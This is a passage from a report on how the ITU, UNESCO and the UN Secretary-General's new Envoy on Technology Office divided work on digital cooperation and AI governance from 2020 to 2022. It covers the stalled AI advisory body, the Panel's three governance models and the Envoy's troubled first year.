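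By then the two agencies had a fairly clear division of labour. UNESCO led on ethical norms, the ITU led on capacity and technical standards, and they shared the job of coordinating everyone else. This division, which nobody seems to have planned, followed from what each agency had already been doing. It also arose because UNESCO's members wanted a text on AI, while the ITU's members could not agree to discuss one.

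The working group also took on part of Guterres's second gap, but only within the UN. Its members were UN organizations, so it could not bring in governments, companies or civil society, as the proposed advisory body would. In July, the HLCP's members stressed that they wanted to avoid duplication and mentioned a broader UN strategy on AI being prepared under Guterres. The record of their discussion doesn't mention the advisory body, which he had announced seven weeks earlier.

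### What happened to the advisory body

Governments, civil society groups and UN entities held a series of consultations on AI in 2020. In April 2021 the United Nations reported that consultations on the advisory body were continuing, now with an online platform for comments as well. The only finished product it reported was a guide to existing AI strategies and ethics documents, compiled by a group of UN agencies. The ITU said on its AI for Good website that the Envoy's Office was coordinating the creation of the body. The ITU's description includes the exchange of views on standards but omits the phrase about existing mandates, which is surprising because the ITU had more reason than most to want it included.

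Guterres had set no deadline for the body, but at the end of 2021, a year and a half after the announcement, it still did not exist, and the UN had not publicly explained why. There are several possible reasons. The Office was only set up in early 2021 and also had the rest of the Roadmap to look after. Governments spent much of that year negotiating UNESCO's text and may not have wanted a second discussion of AI principles at the same time. Deciding which states, companies and campaigners would get seats may also have been contentious, since Guterres had already received complaints about his choices for the Panel.

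The Secretary-General's attention had also moved on. In *Our Common Agenda*, in September 2021, he suggested that the proposed Global Digital Compact could "promote regulation of artificial intelligence" in line with shared global values. That was more ambitious than an advisory body, since governments would have to agree to it, but he listed it only as something the Compact might cover. The ITU had argued for universal connectivity when it contributed to the preparation of *Our Common Agenda*. When the United Nations next reported on the Roadmap, in July 2022, it quoted the line about regulation and did not mention the advisory body.

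Guterres eventually appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Apolitical's *Government AI 100 2026* (2026) gives that date for the appointment of one of the body's members.

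## How did the ITU and the new Office of the Envoy on Technology share the work?

In its first year, the Envoy's Office mostly convened meetings and wrote reports, while the ITU and other agencies did the technical work. The Office was new and very small, and it had no permanent head until June 2022. It was coordinating the proposed AI advisory body, and in principle it could have become a rival to the ITU.

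### Where the Envoy came from

The Panel mentioned an Envoy on Technology but did not quite recommend one. In Recommendation 5A, which the United Nations reprinted in the Roadmap, it urged Guterres to open a consultation on new mechanisms for digital cooperation, starting from the Panel's three models. It also suggested a global commitment on shared values and objectives, in time for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. It then added that it understood Guterres might appoint an Envoy as part of this process. The phrasing suggests that the idea came from Guterres's own staff, who had raised it in 2018.

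Guterres told the IGF in 2019 that he would "soon appoint a Technology Envoy", according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021). Under paragraph 74 of the Roadmap, the Envoy would advise the UN's senior leaders on technology trends, advocate for digital cooperation, and be a "first port of call" for governments, companies and campaigners dealing with the UN on digital matters.

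Paragraph 74 doesn't mention coordinating the UN agencies, but that soon became part of the Envoy's job. *UN outlines plan to unite isolated digitalization efforts* (Cheney, 2020) quotes Hochschild as saying that the Envoy would have "a loose coordination role" in bringing together UN initiatives that had been "somewhat siloed". By November 2020, ninety organizations were quoting a job description that began with "greater coordination between UN agencies", in a letter attached to APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper* (2022), which digital rights groups sent to Guterres.

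Paragraph 75 was potentially more worrying for the agencies. In it, Guterres promised to map digital work throughout the UN system and "assess where there is room for consolidation and strengthening". An agency with large digital programmes could reasonably have read "consolidation" as a threat. But in October 2021, sixteen months after the Roadmap's launch, the Office still described the mapping as something it "will be undertaking" with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

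### Two mandates

The Office belonged to the UN Secretariat, the staff who work for the Secretary-General. It had no treaty, member states or standards of its own, so it could not do a large part of the ITU's work. The ITU was little involved in some of the Office's subjects, such as disinformation.

| Task | ITU | Envoy's Office |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequencies and satellite orbits | Governments decide at ITU conferences | No role |
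| Technical standards | Members write and approve them | No role |
| Connectivity and training | Runs programmes and collects statistics | Supports and publicizes them |
| Free expression and disinformation online | Little role | Joins or leads UN working groups |
| Advising UN leaders | As one agency among many | Main task |
| Contact for governments and companies | Mostly for its members, on telecommunications | For everyone, on all digital matters |
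| Coordinating UN agencies | On WSIS, and on AI with UNESCO | Informally, across the Roadmap |

The ITU and the Office could overlap in the last two rows. A telecommunications ministry would normally have taken a question for the UN to the ITU, where its government had a vote, and Guterres did not say when it should go to the Office in New York instead. The agencies already had a group for coordinating their digital work, the UN Group on the Information Society, which follows up on WSIS. The ITU was vice-chair in early 2021 and chair a year later. The Office joined the group's meetings and did not try to replace it.

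### The three governance models

The Panel's three models for global digital cooperation would have affected the ITU more than the Envoy did, because they concerned where governments and others would discuss digital policy and who would write the rules. The Panel did not work out how any of the models would affect the ITU, so the consequences below are inferences.

The IGF Plus model would add three things to the existing IGF: a "cooperation accelerator" to bring institutions together on particular issues, a "policy incubator" to help draft norms where there were gaps, and an observatory and help desk to advise governments. The IGF would still make no binding decisions, so it would not threaten the ITU's treaties and standards. But the help desk would do work similar to that of the ITU's development sector, and a stronger IGF would compete with the WSIS Forum for ministers' time.

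The **distributed co-governance** model is based on how the internet's technical bodies work. Networks of governments, companies and experts would form around a problem and design voluntary norms, which governments could decide whether to turn into law. This model probably suited the ITU least, since companies help to write standards there but only governments vote. The ITU could have joined such networks, but would have had no special standing in them.

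The **digital commons** model treats parts of the digital world as a shared resource, like the sea and outer space. Each issue would have its own track, led by an organization such as a UN agency or a group of companies, and a yearly meeting would gather the lessons. The ITU would have been an obvious choice to lead a track on connectivity. The follow-up roundtables, with their champions, already somewhat resembled this arrangement.

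The ITU was a key constituent of the roundtable on these models, but Zhao's March 2020 report to its Council does not record what the ITU argued there. Zhao also took no position on the models in his statement on the Roadmap.

Some of the ITU's member governments expressed a view through EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, rather than the ITU. EuroDIG consulted governments, companies and civil society groups on the Panel's report. *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) found that participants favoured IGF Plus and that nobody expressed support for the other two models. Some rejected these as unnecessary and likely to create complex, duplicated structures. Several stressed that even a stronger IGF should not become a place for negotiations.

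Guterres also leaned toward IGF Plus. In the Roadmap, he described "momentum" behind it, although he also wrote that some states were considering a national or regional trial of distributed co-governance. He backed a more focused IGF agenda and a new high-level body that would pass the IGF's recommendations to organizations with the power to act on them. The ITU would presumably be one of those organizations, so IGF Plus could have given it more work without taking away any of its existing responsibilities.

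Germany and the United Arab Emirates suggested tying the Envoy to the IGF as well. In their 2020 options paper, they saw room for a "personal and institutional overlap" between the two. By April 2021 the United Nations had sent governments a questionnaire about the high-level body and held a public consultation, but the body did not yet exist.

### The Office's first year

Guterres appointed Hochschild as Envoy on 22 January 2021 and put him on paid leave five days later. According to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021), three women had accused him of abuse of authority and harassment in 2019 and 2020. PassBlue later counted four complaints. Hochschild denied wrongdoing. Sources told PassBlue that the investigation had confirmed evidence for some of the complaints and that he was challenging its findings. The UN had not published the findings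 by mid-December.

Guterres's spokesman said the Secretary-General had not known of the accusations when he made the appointment. Politico found that a member of his senior staff had received an email on 11 December 2020 from a former subordinate of Hochschild's who wanted advice on filing a complaint.

Some governments were also unhappy about how Guterres had made the choice. Hochschild called himself "a relative newcomer to the tech field". Governments had nominated candidates with more experience in technology, including Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who had helped run the Panel's secretariat. Former staff and diplomats told Politico that none of these candidates got an interview. In October 2020, civil society groups had asked for an open selection process. One of the groups, Access Now, said they heard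 nothing back.

Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, took charge of the Office in February 2021 and kept her other job. In October she had three colleagues there, all from the team that had organized the UN's 75th anniversary.

The Office's funding was also uncertain and, unlike the ITU's, depended partly on what donors thought of the Envoy. A fundraising proposal from July 2020 put the Office's total budget at about $3.3 million, which had to come from donors because the UN's regular budget did not cover it. The funding in hand ran only to the end of 2021, and the investigation made it harder to raise more, according to The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct*.

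*Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2021), by the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, says the Office's small team coordinated the follow-up roundtables, which had more than 100 participants, and spoke at over 50 events organized by others. The team also coordinated a group of UN agencies on freedom of expression and social media. But UN agencies were responsible for many of the concrete results the paper lists, such as the schools connected by Giga.

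In December 2021 the UN decided not to renew Hochschild's contract. He appealed, and the UN extended the contract to the end of January 2022. Spatolisano became Acting Envoy that month, as ITU's *Maria-Francesca Spatolisano* records, and the UN advertised the post. Guterres appointed Gill on 10 June 2022, according to WSA's *Amandeep Gill*.

### How the ITU responded

Zhao welcomed the Roadmap on 12 June 2020, the day after its launch, in a statement that the ITU adapted for its website. He looked forward to more cooperation with "all interested stakeholders, including the future Tech Envoy". His tone was friendly, but he treated the Envoy as one partner among many and did not mention a coordinating role. This may not be significant, since Guterres had not yet chosen anyone for the post.

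He was more specific about the ITU's own work. He committed it to developing the connectivity baseline, offered to help UNDP create the joint facility and announced a study of what universal broadband would cost. He also described the 2019 radio conference's decisions on satellites and high-altitude platforms, which no UN office in New York had the authority to make. He did not mention AI, although the Roadmap had just announced an advisory body on it.

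Zhao's 2020 to 2022 reports to the Council on cooperation with the UN are equally polite. The 2021 report, dated 23 March, has a section on collaboration with the "Special Envoy on Technology" but doesn't mention that the Envoy had been on leave for almost two months. The 2022 report refers to the Envoy's Office instead.

None of the three reports mentions a dispute with UN headquarters, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, because an agency head would be unlikely to complain about the Secretary-General in a document for member governments. The reports' annexes list the benefits of each inter-agency group that the ITU belonged to. The first benefit listed for the HLCP is to "enhance ITU's visibility and lead" on subjects that include AI and digital cooperation. The ITU was therefore seeking a lead on digital cooperation, for which Guterres had made the Envoy the UN's focal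 point.

ITU staff were franker in *UN developments on digital technologies and cooperation*, a slide presentation of 30 August 2021 for a group of member states preparing the ITU's strategic and financial plans for 2024 to 2027. Their main lesson was that "digital is everywhere at the UN these days", so the ITU urgently had to decide what it did and did not want to do. The staff warned of more competition between agencies, waste from duplicated work, and an ITU "stretched too thin". They also saw "huge opportunities" in working with agencies that had "deeper pockets".

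ITU staff also warned that the UN's new enthusiasm for digital issues could create "possible parallel tracks with ITU's mandates in the technical realm", and gave universal connectivity as an example. Connectivity was where the ITU had its strongest position in the Roadmap process, and it had led the roundtable on the subject, but its staff apparently still did not think the ITU's role in it was secure.

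The presentation cites the Secretary-General's priorities, new UN resolutions and the digital strategies of other UN bodies as examples of the changed landscape, and it does not criticize the Envoy's Office. It lists 18 UN work streams on digital technology apart from the Roadmap. The Office was a small part of a larger problem for the ITU. The staff suggested, for member states to consider, that the ITU explain more clearly what it was good at and build closer ties with the rest of the UN. These suggestions were not ITU policy.

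### Joint work and duplication

In practice, the ITU and the Office worked together fairly easily. They launched a website on digital training with UNDP. The Office also sat on Giga's interim advisory board and organized an event on satellite connections during the ITU's Emerging Technology Week.

The ITU and the Envoy's Office had one joint AI project, AI for Road Safety, which aims to use AI to prevent traffic deaths and injuries. It began at an AI for Good webinar in October 2021, and the ITU led it with the Envoy's Office and the UN's road safety envoy. The project suited both sides because it gave the Office practical work and did not require the ITU to settle who should speak for the UN on regulating AI.

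The ITU had led the work on connectivity, with the Office helping, but the Office began to take a larger role with *Our Common Agenda*. The Office coordinated the UN's work on the plan's digital parts, including the proposed Global Digital Compact, and the ITU was one of the agencies working with it. Member states in the ITU's planning group "strongly suggested" that the ITU keep working very closely with the Office and other UN bodies.

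Open disagreement about duplication mostly concerned the Panel's proposals, not the Office. The Europeans who answered EuroDIG's consultation generally wanted to improve existing arrangements. They were equally wary of creating new ones and of giving intergovernmental organizations more to do, which would rule out both a new agency and a larger role for the ITU. Most were sceptical about the help desks and opposed a new global commitment on digital security because so many initiatives already existed. They also wanted to give current AI initiatives more time before anyone worked out detailed plans for audits and certification.

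Yet all of them welcomed a Tech Envoy. They seem to have expected the Envoy to connect existing bodies, and some wanted the Envoy to begin by strengthening the IGF. Carvell also described the post as a successor to an earlier special adviser on internet governance, so they may not have seen it as a new institution.

Civil society groups wanted an Envoy with more influence. In their letter of November 2020, APC and the other signatories asked the future Envoy to explain how the role would work day to day, and listed the Broadband Commission and the ITU's work on the environmental effects of AI among the efforts the Envoy should collaborate with. They also proposed that the Envoy monitor the UN's partnerships with technology companies, as "if not a gatekeeper, at least a minder". They did not single out the ITU, but such monitoring would have affected it more than most agencies because its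 members include hundreds of companies and other organizations.

The Office later became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and in 2026 it co-chairs a UN working group on digital technologies with the ITU. The ITU and UNESCO also coordinate the secretariat for a new UN global dialogue on AI governance, while the Office coordinates the secretariat for a new UN scientific panel on AI.
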